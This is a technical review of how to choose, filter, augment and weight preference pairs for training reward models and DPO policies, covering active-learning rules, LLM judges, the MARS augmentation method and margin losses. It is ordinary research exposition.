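Zhao and Jun prove that this can save a lot of labels. In their example, each of n pairs depends on its own feature, and every gap is 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A rule that uses only the width of the intervals spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of n/ε² labels, while theirs needs about n + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

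Another test of the rule used human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reward model was a single linear layer on top of embeddings from a small Google model, Gemma 2, and each batch contained 50 pairs. Across 50 runs, the rule gave higher average accuracy on held-out pairs than random selection and four other rules. The D-optimal rule started well but levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up.

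In a second test, each trained reward model chose the best of eight responses for each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger public reward models scored the choices. The results favoured Zhao and Jun's rule over all five alternatives at all three labelling budgets, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. Its advantage over the D-optimal rule was smaller than its advantage over some of the others.

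None of this supports choosing only near-ties. Zhao and Jun also ran a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 close ones, in which the close pairs all shared one direction of difference. Plain uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the close pairs, learned little about the other directions, and did far worse than every other method, including random selection. Their own rule avoids this because the half-width is large for pairs unlike any labelled so far.

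The proof assumes that no pair is an exact tie. On a tied pair, the interval keeps narrowing but in general never excludes zero, so the rule would never finish with it. The goal is also questionable for RLHF, because it gives a 51–49 pair the same importance as a 95–5 pair. A policy that writes the less popular response to a 51–49 pair gives only slightly fewer people the response they prefer. Zhao and Jun leave open how much their reward model's better performance would improve the policy.

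### Covering many kinds of difference

Shen and colleagues recommend pairs with moderate gaps that together cover a wide range of differences. They want the reward model to rank all the responses to a prompt correctly, so they need good estimates of all the weights. They apply the D-optimal rule to the features in the network's last layer, taking p from the current model's predictions. A second version also includes the information from labels already collected, so that new pairs don't duplicate it.

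There are too many possible batches of 500 from 22,500 candidates to check them all, so Shen and colleagues start from the whole pool. They calculate how much the determinant would change if each pair in turn counted for slightly less, and keep the pairs with the largest effect.

They compared eight selection methods on responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from the same Anthropic data that Zhao and Jun used, but the labels came from a public reward model, which was also the standard for evaluation. They measured how well each trained model's ranking of 500 responses per prompt matched the public model's ranking, and how highly the public model scored the response that the trained model ranked first. The two D-optimal rules did best on both measures, and their results varied less from run to run.

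They also tried comparing responses to different prompts, which helped in most cases and helped uncertainty sampling most. The information formula suggests a reason. Two responses to the same prompt that nearly tie are often alike, so d is small, while responses to different prompts can tie and still differ in many ways. The benefit may not carry over to human labellers, because a reward model can score any two texts but a person may have no real preference between a poem and a piece of tax advice.

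Zhao and Jun found that the D-optimal rule performed worse than their own, and Shen and colleagues found that it performed better than uncertainty sampling. These results are compatible. Both groups did well with rules that account for how much the existing labels cover, and both found that closeness alone is a poor way to choose pairs.

### Pairing strong responses with weak ones

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) looks for large gaps instead. The researchers collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models and used an ensemble to estimate each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then chose two of the 30 responses, and a large language model judged which was better.

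The DeltaUCB rule picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in score, comparing an optimistic estimate for one response with a pessimistic estimate for the other. The DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) rule draws two random sets of scores from the ensemble's plausible range, then pairs the best response under one set with the worst under the other.

Melikidze and colleagues tested each selection method by using its pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model. The policy's score is an average over four benchmarks covering maths, following instructions, truthfulness and general chat. The reward model's score comes from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

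| Method | Responses it pairs | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The two with the most uncertain comparison | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that both look good | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | One that looks good, one that looks bad | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible gap | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
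| MaxMin | The best and the worst | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | One from a large Qwen model, one from a small one | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, which choose pairs with large gaps, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 random pairs did. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, but DRTS also led by more than the noise threshold on the other three benchmarks.

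DeltaQwen trained the best policy without any labels, by assuming that a model with 32 billion parameters writes better responses than one with 0.6 billion. The policy therefore benefits mainly from seeing a good response next to a clearly worse one, rather than from the information in the labels. But DeltaQwen was by far the worst method in the table for training the reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in its pairs.

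A method's rank for the policy is thus a poor guide to its rank for the reward model. InfoMax matched or slightly beat random selection for the reward model but was clearly worse for the policy. Testing it only on RewardBench 2 would have led to the wrong conclusion about DPO.

### Why the recommendations differ

Part of the disagreement over which pairs to label comes from different goals. Near-ties are most useful for predicting the winner of every pair, because the other winners are already clear. Estimating reward weights accurately requires pairs with moderate reward gaps and wide coverage. DPO trains the policy on the two responses themselves, so a pair can be useful even when its label is predictable in advance.

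The choice of candidates matters too. With 30 models of very different sizes, a large gap usually means one response is good and the other bad. Lin and colleagues drew three responses per prompt from the policy they were training, where large gaps are presumably rarer. One of the rules they tested favours pairs with a large predicted gap, as Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024. On the Llama-2 model, this rule did worse than random selection. Lin and colleagues suggest that, once the reward estimates were reasonably accurate, it kept choosing pairs the model already ranked correctly.

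How label noise should affect the choice of pairs depends on the goal. If the goal is to estimate the reward, careless labellers are a reason to avoid pairs with very large reward gaps. Suppose that labellers choose at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and that the reward model allows for it. A label on a tied pair then keeps 81% of its information about the reward, but a label on a pair with a gap of 4 keeps only 23%, because a choice of the lower-reward option is probably a slip.

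For DPO, how often the label points to the better response matters more. The same careless labellers choose the better response 59% of the time for a 60–40 pair and 93% of the time at a gap of 4. A developer who trains on each pair once, with one label, therefore has good reason to prefer the large gap. Melikidze and colleagues explain their results similarly, as they regard comparisons between two strong answers as a noisier training signal.

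Disagreement between labellers could weaken the case for choosing pairs with large predicted gaps, because a reward model can predict as large a gap for a pair that labellers disagree on as for any other. Among responses of similar quality, a rule that favours large gaps may select pairs in which one response is much longer, or refuses the request, and people strongly disagree about which is better. The risk is probably smaller when one response comes from a far weaker model, because most people will agree on which response is worse.

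### How much active selection gains over random selection

An early paper, *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), proved that picking prompts at random can produce a policy that fails badly on some prompt. The proof uses a very large set of prompts, all but one of which teach the reward model the same thing, while the remaining prompt requires it to learn something different. With a million prompts and 10,000 labels, random selection misses that prompt 99% of the time, and the reward model then gets it wrong.

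The proof is correct, but it concerns a policy's performance on its worst prompt. The policy in the example does well on the other 999,999 prompts, so its average performance is barely lower. The result matters for rare but serious requests and has little bearing on ordinary win rates.

Their own rule, APO, picks the pair whose feature difference d the existing labels cover least. They tested it on film reviews, using the small language model GPT-2 and a sentiment classifier that labelled the more positive text as preferred. A reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on 40% chosen at random. A policy trained with 10% of the pairs, chosen by APO, beat the policy from the best random selection 60 to 40.

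APO also won by 60 to 40 on Anthropic's dialogue data with a 2-billion-parameter model, but Das and colleagues had built the training pool to contain many close pairs. Of its 8,000 pairs, 4,500 had a gap between −1 and 1 according to a public reward model, and only 1,000 had a gap above 3. They note that random selection is more likely to do badly in such a pool, so a developer would probably see a smaller advantage for APO with an ordinary pool.

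Later comparisons gave mixed results. Lin and colleagues' rule resembles APO but measures d by the gradient of the policy's implicit reward, meaning how each of the policy's parameters would have to change to raise that reward. Their rule produced policies with higher average reward than random selection did on three models and two data sets, although the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the policies. APO performed inconsistently in their tests. On one combination of model and data, all the methods had reached similar rewards by the last round. Lin and colleagues expect the choice of rule to matter less for larger models and for very noisy data, which suggests that active learning may help less with ambiguous pairs.

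In Melikidze and colleagues' table, double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection for both the policy and the reward model, despite its good theoretical guarantees for finding the best response. MaxMinLCB, another rule designed to find the best response, also did worse than random selection for both. Random selection was generally a strong baseline for reward models, probably because it produces varied pairs. It also did well with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, once the data set was large.

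*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares two ways of choosing pairs in online DPO, where the current policy writes new candidate responses as training proceeds. One selects pairs at random, and the other filters first by the policy's uncertainty and then by the reward gap. With the same labelling budget for both, the paper finds that random selection is hard to beat. One likely reason is that a strong policy's own responses already form a rich and relevant pool, so a selection rule has less to add.

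Rules chosen for one model may not suit another, either. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the same 2-billion-parameter model on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference data sets. One data set gave one version its highest win rate and the other its lowest. Developers often keep preference labels for years and reuse them on new models, so a random sample is a safer long-term purchase than a batch chosen to fill the gaps in a model they will soon replace.

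### Most of the labels came from a single judge

Most of these experiments used simulated labels, because a selection rule may ask about any pair and hiring people to answer is expensive.

| Experiment | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, two-dimensional example | A simulated Bradley-Terry model |
| Zhao and Jun, 100-pair simulation | A simulation with known reward weights |
| Shen and colleagues, chatbot responses | A public reward model |
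| Lin and colleagues | Public reward models |
| Das and colleagues, film reviews | A sentiment classifier |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model that scores each response |
| Zhao and Jun, Anthropic data | People, with one stored label per pair |

Labels from a Bradley-Terry model contain near-ties but no diverging pairs, because every label comes from the same underlying reward plus noise. The same is true of labels from any judge that gives each response one score, since a single score per response can't represent opposite preferences. These experiments therefore can't show whether a selection rule wastes labels on pairs that divide people.

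A judge that always picks the response with the higher score also removes the noise from near-ties. The classifier in the film-review experiment could tell a score of 0.51 from one of 0.50 every time, so its labels on close pairs would be far more useful than human labels. Results from such judges may therefore overstate the benefit of any rule that selects close pairs.

Zhao and Jun's test on the Anthropic data contains real human disagreement, but each pair has only one label, so nobody can tell which pairs people disagree on. If the public is divided on a pair, the label records one person's view, and the test counts the opposite prediction as an error.

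MultiPref already has four individual labels for each pair, so it would allow a better test with little extra work. Whenever a rule selects a pair, the experimenter could reveal one of the four labels at random and keep the other three hidden. If pairs were selected at random, about 39% of those in a batch would have conflicting labels. A rule whose batches contain many more than that is using its labelling budget on disagreements that another label of the same kind will not resolve.

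## Handling doubtful pairs already in the data

Active learning helps with labels a developer has not yet bought. Most developers also have labelled pairs to which the current reward model gives a small or negative reward gap. A developer can handle such a pair in five ways, each based on an assumption about why the gap is small or negative.

- Keeping the pair assumes that the noise in its label will average out over many similar pairs.
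- Dropping it assumes that the label is more likely to mislead the model than to teach it anything.
- Relabelling it assumes that a second answer might differ from the first, and that the difference would be informative.
- Passing it to a stronger judge, usually a large language model, assumes that one response really is better and that the judge can tell which.
- Generating more pairs like it assumes that the label is right and that the model has seen too few examples.

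### When a negative gap points to an error

The gap should come from a reward model that did not train on the pair. A large network can fit a wrong label, and the pair then has a clearly positive gap and looks correctly labeled. One remedy is to split the data into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four.

Even then, a gap near zero is poor evidence of an error. Suppose labellers choose at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model's gaps are correct, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a label was chosen at random.

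| Reward gap of the labelled pair | Chance that an attentive labeller gives this label | Chance that the labeller chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| −1 | 27% | 17% |
| −3 | 5% | 54% |
| −5 | 0.7% | 89% |

A label with a gap of 0 is no more suspect than the average label in the data set, but one with a gap of −3 is more likely than not to be a random choice. A search for errors should therefore start with the most negative gaps.

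The calculation fails where the reward model is wrong, such as on a kind of pair it has rarely seen. It also fails on diverging pairs, because reward models tend to give them gaps as large as those for agreed pairs. A label from someone who prefers the lower-scored response will then have a strongly negative gap and look like a mistake.

### Relabelling without changing the split

Relabelling only the pairs that the model gets "wrong" can distort the data. Suppose 100 similar pairs have one label each, 60 favouring the A-type response and 40 the B-type, and the model has learned the correct gap of 0.41. The 40 pairs labelled B then have a gap of −0.41, so only they would be relabelled.

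If the developer drops those 40, the remaining 60 labels are unanimous and training will push the gap up without limit. If the developer relabels the 40 pairs and keeps only the new labels, about 24 will switch to A. The split becomes 84–16, which corresponds to a gap of 1.66, four times the correct value. Keeping both the old and new labels avoids this, because 84 labels for A and 56 for B is still a 60–40 split.

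To discard the old label outright, a developer needs some reason other than the model's disagreement with it, such as a failed fact check.

### Dropping pairs by difficulty or reward gap

The evidence for dropping pairs comes mostly from experiments that train a policy. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) measures a pair's difficulty by its validation loss, which is its loss when held out of training. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, this is another way of measuring the gap between the two responses' rewards. Across four starting models on the public UltraFeedback-binarized data set, training on the difficult examples lowered the win rate by 9.4%.

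The paper describes these examples as overly difficult, but wrong labels and minority preferences can produce the same high loss. The result supports leaving high-loss pairs out of policy training, whatever made them difficult. It supports leaving them out of a reward model's data less strongly, because the model can't learn how people's preferences are divided without the dissenting labels.

The filter's strictness may matter less than expected. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) trains a policy on pairs drawn from its own responses and those of a stronger teacher model, and selects pairs by the difference between the two responses' rubric scores. Raising the required difference from one point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, and was highest at a required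 difference of three points.

That fits the earlier finding by Melikidze and colleagues that a few thousand clear pairs can train a good policy with DPO. But the stricter settings also changed the number of training updates and used more of the teacher's responses. The experiment had no unfiltered run, so the paper relies on a 2024 comparison by Rosset and colleagues for evidence that filtering beats keeping every pair.

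The pairs a filter keeps also depend on which model supplies the gap. *Less is More* (2025) compares the external gap, which comes from a separate reward model, with the implicit gap, which comes from a policy trained with DPO. These gaps often differ. Two external reward models can also give different gaps, even when they score about the same on a standard benchmark, so a pair with a large gap under one may be nearly tied under the other. The paper's method, BeeS, gives low priority to any pair with a small gap under even one of its sources.

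Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, also find that external and implicit gaps often conflict on the same pair. Their metric, alignment potential, combines the two to measure how far the policy's implicit gap still has to move. For example, BeeS would rank a pair with an external gap of 3 and an implicit gap of 0.1 near the bottom because the implicit gap is small. Huang and colleagues would consider the same pair valuable because the better response is clear and the policy has yet to learn it.

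The right treatment depends on whether the external gap is correct, which cannot be determined from the two numbers alone. Agreement between models also does not mean that people agree. Two reward models trained on similar data may both favour long answers, and will then assign a large gap to a pair on which people disagree about length.

### How MARS generates more small-gap pairs

MARS takes the opposite approach and multiplies the pairs that these filters remove. In its latest version, *MARS* (2026) stands for "Margin and Semantic-Aware Data Augmentation for Reward Modeling", where "margin" means the reward gap. The first version, by Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), had a different subtitle and used only the gap. It sets out the basic loop:

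1. The current reward model scores every labelled pair, and MARS takes the absolute value of each gap.
2. MARS divides a fixed augmentation budget among the pairs, giving each a share proportional to e^(−τ × |gap|), so smaller gaps get more. The constant τ controls how strongly the budget favours them.
3. A paraphrasing model rewrites both responses in each pair. MARS then combines every version of the preferred response with every version of the other one, and each combination inherits the original label.
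4. The new pairs join the data, the reward model trains again, and the cycle repeats with updated gaps.

In the third step, one paraphrase of each response turns one pair into four, and two paraphrases of each turn it into nine.

The latest version adds semantic distance, a measure of how much two texts differ in meaning, as a second layer meant to sharpen the contrast between the preferred response and the other. This addresses a real weakness, because a pair with a small gap provides little information if its responses barely differ, as the formula in the previous section showed. But semantic distance does not separate useful trade-offs from diverging pairs, because the responses in a diverging pair usually differ greatly in meaning too.

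### The argument from curvature

Bhattacharjee and colleagues justify the focus on small gaps by the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the model's weights change. Steeper curvature narrows the range of weights that fit the data almost equally well and makes training more stable.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, one pair contributes curvature of p(1 − p) × d dᵀ, the same expression as for a label's information in the previous section. Small-gap pairs therefore add the most curvature for a given difference in features.

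The theorem compares the original data with a mixture of original and augmented pairs. It assumes that every original pair has an absolute gap of at least some value, and that every augmented pair has an absolute gap below a smaller value. It also assumes that the augmented pairs cover every direction of feature difference at least β times as well as the original pairs do. The mixture then has at least this many times the original curvature in every direction:

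α + (1 − α) × β × c(augmented gap) / c(original gap)

In this formula, α is the share of original pairs and c(gap) is p(1 − p). Suppose a third of the pairs are original, the original gaps are at least 2, the augmented gaps are at most 0.5, and β is 1. Since c(0.5) is about 2.2 times c(2), curvature rises by at least 80%.

The assumptions fit MARS poorly. Its augmented pairs are paraphrases of small-gap pairs already in the data, so the original gaps cannot all be large. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this and call the assumption a simplification that treats small-gap pairs as outliers. The condition on β is also hard to meet, since a paraphrase differs from its original mainly in wording and may add curvature only in directions the original pair already covered.

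They also sorted 1,000 pairs into five groups by absolute gap and found more curvature in the groups with smaller gaps, measured both by the average of p(1 − p) and by curvature in the weakest direction. The first result follows from the formula, so the second is more informative.

A more serious problem is that curvature does not depend on the label. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both the gap and d but leaves p(1 − p) and d dᵀ unchanged. The theorem's case for augmentation would therefore hold even if every label in the data set were wrong. Steeper curvature makes the model settle more firmly on whatever answer the labels indicate.

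Curvature measures information only when the labels are independent. If nine people label a pair independently, their labels carry nine times as much information as one person's. The formula gives the same ninefold increase for nine paraphrased copies of one labeled pair, although together they carry little more information than the original.

### What augmentation does to a faulty label

A model that is partway to fitting a wrong label may give that pair a gap near zero, so wrongly labelled pairs could easily receive more paraphrases than the rest. If 10% of the labels in a data set are wrong, and wrongly labelled pairs get two paraphrases of each response while correctly labelled pairs get one, the share of wrong labels rises to 20%. Uniform augmentation, which gives every pair the same budget, would leave it at 10%.

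MARS uses the absolute gap, so a pair at −5 gets no more copies than a pair at +5. This offers some protection, because the pairs most likely to be mislabeled are not the ones it copies most. For the same reason, it does not concentrate on pairs that the model confidently ranks wrongly.

On a diverging pair, augmentation makes one person's choice look unanimous. If the public splits evenly, the correct gap is 0, but nine copies of one label all push the gap in the same direction, much like training on that label nine times. A near-tie has the same problem, since MARS would be copying a nearly random label.

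Paraphrasing can also remove the reason for the label. Labellers often disagree about length, format or style, and if someone preferred a response because it was a tidy list, the label no longer applies once a paraphrase turns the list into a paragraph. *Limited Preference Data?* generates synthetic pairs as embeddings instead of text, which is 18 times faster than the text-based method it compares against. It proves that these pairs approximately keep the original preference order. This helps if the original order is right, but the method would also copy a wrong order.

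### What MARS gains over uniform augmentation

The experiments in the first version were small. Each reward model trained on 1,000 original pairs from one of three data sets, with an augmentation budget of 2,000 per round. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, MARS reached a pairwise accuracy of 66%, while the alternatives reached 60% to 62%. MARS was also the most accurate on the other two data sets.

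The effect on the policy was smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the reward models to train two policies of about a billion parameters each, and a 3-billion-parameter language model judged the results. MARS beat policies trained with uniform augmentation between 51% and 53% of the time in five of six comparisons, and 58% of the time in the sixth. On a test of 500 prompts, the margin of error would be about four points, so only the 58% result would be clearly above 50%. None of the comparisons included a policy whose reward model was trained without augmentation, so they cannot show whether augmentation helped the policy.

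The results are harder to interpret because τ was set to 0.1 in these experiments. At that value, a pair with a gap of 3 still gets 74% as much of the budget as a pair with a gap of 0. The allocation was probably close to uniform unless the gaps were very large, so we can learn little from the experiments about the effect of strong targeting. The latest version of the paper reports gains over existing methods on more reward models and on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and AlpacaEval, but none of these tests isolates pairs on which people disagree.

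### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter model for most comparisons and DeepSeek-R1 as the judge for the rest. The smaller model reads both responses together and predicts the gap between them. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger and reasons at length before giving a verdict.

Their uncertainty score measures how far a pair lies from the training data:

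u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

Here φ lists the pair's features, λ is a scaling constant, and Σ is the inverse of an information matrix much like the one in D-optimal selection. If the training pairs covered similar features well, u is close to 1. It rises for unfamiliar pairs, whether or not the predicted gap is small. A familiar near-tie therefore stays with the reward model, which is sensible because a judge cannot remove the uncertainty of a near-tie.

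Any pair that scores above a chosen threshold goes to the judge, which picks a winner or declares a tie. Xu and colleagues convert a win into a probability close to 1 and a tie into 0.5, then turn that probability back into a reward gap. They compared this with sending the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table gives their results on RewardBench, whose pairs have a known better response.

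| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, most uncertain pairs | Time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

Sending the judge the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs gave about the same accuracy as sending a random 42.5%, and took less than half the time, even though uncertain pairs take longer to judge.

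The policy gained less. Xu and colleagues trained policies with and without the judge and tested them on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The win rate was 28.1% without the judge and 29.8% when the judge handled the most uncertain 18% of comparisons. Sending the judge a similar share chosen at random gave 28.5%. Sending it only 6% at random gave 26.5%, which is lower than with no judge. A few verdicts from a more accurate judge should not do that much harm, so differences of a point or two may well be noise.

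This method scores new responses during policy training and would need changing to sort an existing data set. If a labelled pair is already in the scoring model's training data, its score will tend to be low even if its label is wrong. The developer would have to compute the score with a model trained on other pairs, as with the reward gaps above.

In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler signal, the difference between the log-probabilities that a judging model assigns to its two possible verdicts. They find that this difference correlates strongly with whether the verdict is correct, and they use it to decide when the model should reflect further. The correlation does not apply to diverging pairs, because they have no correct verdict.

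### Whether a judge's verdict is more than one more opinion

An AI judge improves accuracy more on maths and code than on chat. On RM-Bench, the second benchmark Xu and colleagues used, when the judge handled the most uncertain 44% of pairs, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5% on maths and from 54.2% to 78.3% on code, but only from 67.1% to 73.2% on chat. A judge that works through a calculation or finds a bug has evidence about which response is better that the labeller may have lacked, so its verdict can reasonably overrule a label.

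On a diverging pair, the judge has nothing comparable to find. If half of users want a brisk answer and half want a warm one, the judge can only add its own preference. That may be worse than adding another person's, because different people's labels would eventually reveal the split, while the judge is likely to take the same side on every similar pair. Asking it ten times would measure only its consistency. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a judge picked a winner about as often on MultiPref's conflicting pairs as on those its annotators agreed on.

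Converting a win to a reward gap adds to the problem. If a win counts as a probability of 99%, the gap is 4.6, even if the public is evenly divided and the correct gap is 0. Allowing ties helps with near-ties, but a judge can use a tie to express disagreement among people only if it detects that disagreement.

A judge can be useful on diverging pairs if the developer has already decided what the policy should do. For example, a judge can apply a written refusal rule more consistently than hundreds of contractors can. The resulting labels record the developer's decision, so the developer should not present them as users' preferences.

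### Matching the action to the cause

A small sample of pairs with repeated labels, collected as described earlier, can show which causes are common before the developer applies any rule to the whole data set.

| Likely cause | Evidence for it | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|
| Careless label | Strongly negative gap, and the labeller changes the answer when asked again | Collect more labels and keep the old one with them |
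| Factual mistake by labellers | A fact check or code test contradicts the label | Correct the label, using a strong judge where it can check the answer |
| Near-tie | Repeated labels are ties or slight preferences | Keep it with a target near 50%, or drop it from DPO data; do not augment it |
| Diverging pair | Labellers hold strong, stable and opposite preferences | Keep every label and record who gave it; do not let a judge or majority settle it |
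| Unclear instructions | Labellers interpret the question differently | Rewrite the instructions and relabel |
| Too few similar examples | Labellers agree, but reward models disagree or the uncertainty score is high | Label more pairs of that kind; augment only after checking the label |
| Unknown | One label and a gap near zero | Keep the pair once, without extra weight |

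## What a margin does to the loss

Dropping a doubtful pair removes it altogether, and copying it gives it extra influence. A target margin leaves the pair in the data and changes how far apart the model must score the two responses. It does so with a single subtraction:

loss = −log σ(reward gap − m)

Here m is the target margin, and m = 0 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Setting m = 1 moves the whole curve one unit to the right, so the loss at a gap of 1 is 0.69, the same as the ordinary loss at a gap of 0. Developers take m from labellers' ratings or from a model's own scores, but a given value has the same effect on the loss either way.

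### Adding a margin and weighting the loss

Each training step changes the gap in proportion to the slope of the loss. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, derive that slope for the margin loss. It gives the strength of the push towards a wider gap:

push = 1 − σ(gap − m) = σ(m − gap)

Some developers instead multiply the ordinary loss by a number to make certain pairs count for more. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, interpret this as sampling the stronger preferences repeatedly. The table compares the two methods.

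| Reward gap | Ordinary loss | m = 1 | m = 3 | Ordinary loss × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

At a gap of 1, a margin of 3 and a weight of 3 have almost the same effect, but they differ on pairs the model ranks wrongly. A weight of 3 triples the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap, while a margin can never raise it above 1. If a pair is mislabeled and its gap is −3, the margin barely increases the mistake's influence, and the weight triples it.

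A fixed margin increases the gradient proportionally most on easy pairs, which the model already ranks correctly. At a reward gap of 3, a margin of 3 makes the gradient about ten times as large. Li and colleagues argue that margins focus training on harder pairs, but any such focus has to come from giving those pairs larger margins, as APLOT does.

Unlike a weight, a margin changes the gap at which a pair's loss is lowest. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, tripling the weight of every label triples the push in both directions, so the loss is still lowest at a gap of 0.41. The weight matters only when the same model parameters can't minimize the loss on every pair at once.

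### Where the gap settles when labellers disagree

Suppose a share p of the labels on a pair favours response A, and the loss applies the same m whichever response a label favours. Let d be A's reward minus B's. The labels for A push d up and the labels for B push it down, and the loss is lowest where the two balance:

p / (1 + e^(d−m)) = (1 − p) / (1 + e^(−d−m))

Writing x for e^d turns this into a quadratic equation with one positive solution:

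x = [(2p − 1) + √((2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)e^(−2m))] / [2(1 − p)e^(−m)]

The best gap is the natural logarithm of x.

| Share of labels for A | Best gap, m = 0 | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

When people clearly prefer one response, the margin adds slightly less than m to the gap. When they are almost evenly split, it multiplies the gap by about (1 + e^m)/2, which is 1.9 when m is 1 and 10.5 when m is 3. The margin therefore distorts the gap most, proportionally, on the pairs where people agree least. With a margin of 3, a 51–49 pair gets about the gap that a 60–40 pair should have.

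A positive margin thus widens the gap on every contested pair except one that splits exactly evenly. An adaptive margin can reduce the effect of noise only if it shrinks towards zero on contested pairs, and at zero the loss is the ordinary one. Narrowing the gap below its ordinary size would take a negative margin, and even a very large negative margin can only halve it. With m = −1, the best gap for a 60–40 pair is 0.28.

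The balance changes if m depends on how strongly each labeller felt. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer A, with a margin of 0, and 40 strongly prefer B, with a margin of 3. The best gap is then −0.48, so the reward model ranks B higher although most people chose A. A developer who thinks strong preferences should count for more may want this result, but it will lower pairwise accuracy if the test set records only the majority's choice.

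### When each pair has only one label

Most preference data has one label per pair, so p is effectively 1 and no term in the loss penalizes a larger reward gap. The ordinary loss on such a pair therefore has no minimum, and adding a margin does not give it one.

This problem also arises when statisticians rank players in a tournament. If one group wins every match against the rest, the data put no limit on how much better that group is. Likewise, when a response appears in only one labelled pair, the data put no limit on the gap between its score and the other response's. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) explains that a best set of finite scores exists only if the comparisons connect the competitors suitably, and adds a penalty so that one exists when they don't.

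A margin therefore has an effect only because something stops the gap from growing, such as the end of training. For example, suppose a pair's gap starts at 0, moves independently of other pairs, and grows at each step by a hundredth of the push. The table shows how large the gap becomes.

| Training steps | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 9.9 |

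After 500 steps, a margin of 3 has more than doubled the gap. After 100,000 steps it still adds 3, but that is less than half of the gap without a margin. Regularisation, which penalises large scores or weights, can make the gap stop growing at a finite value. If the developer adds a penalty of 0.05 × gap² to the loss, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.6 without a margin and 3.6 with a margin of 3.

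Real pairs also share parameters, so widening one gap changes others. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, analyse what happens to such a model late in training. They studied classification where one class has far fewer examples than the other, using a loss of this form:

loss = w × log(1 + e^ι × e^(−Δ × score))

The score is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. If the score is the reward gap, ι is the target margin m and w is a loss weight. The theorem covers linear models on separable data, which some choice of model weights classifies perfectly. As the limit on the size of the model's weights relaxes, they come to point in a direction that depends on Δ but not on ι or w. When the values of Δ are equal, this is the direction an ordinary support-vector machine finds, which puts the boundary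 between the classes as far as possible from the closest examples.

When the gap is large, the loss is approximately e^m × e^(−gap), where m is the margin. A margin of 3 multiplies the loss by about 20, but raising the gap from 10 to 20 divides it by about 22,000, so a large enough gap makes the loss small despite any fixed margin. This reasoning also applies when each pair has its own fixed margin, but not when the developer keeps recalculating the margins from the model's current scores.

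*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) proves a matching result for gradient descent itself. Weighting the loss has the same limitation. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) notes that class weights often have little effect on easily separable data, because a model that already fits every label remains optimal when the weights change.

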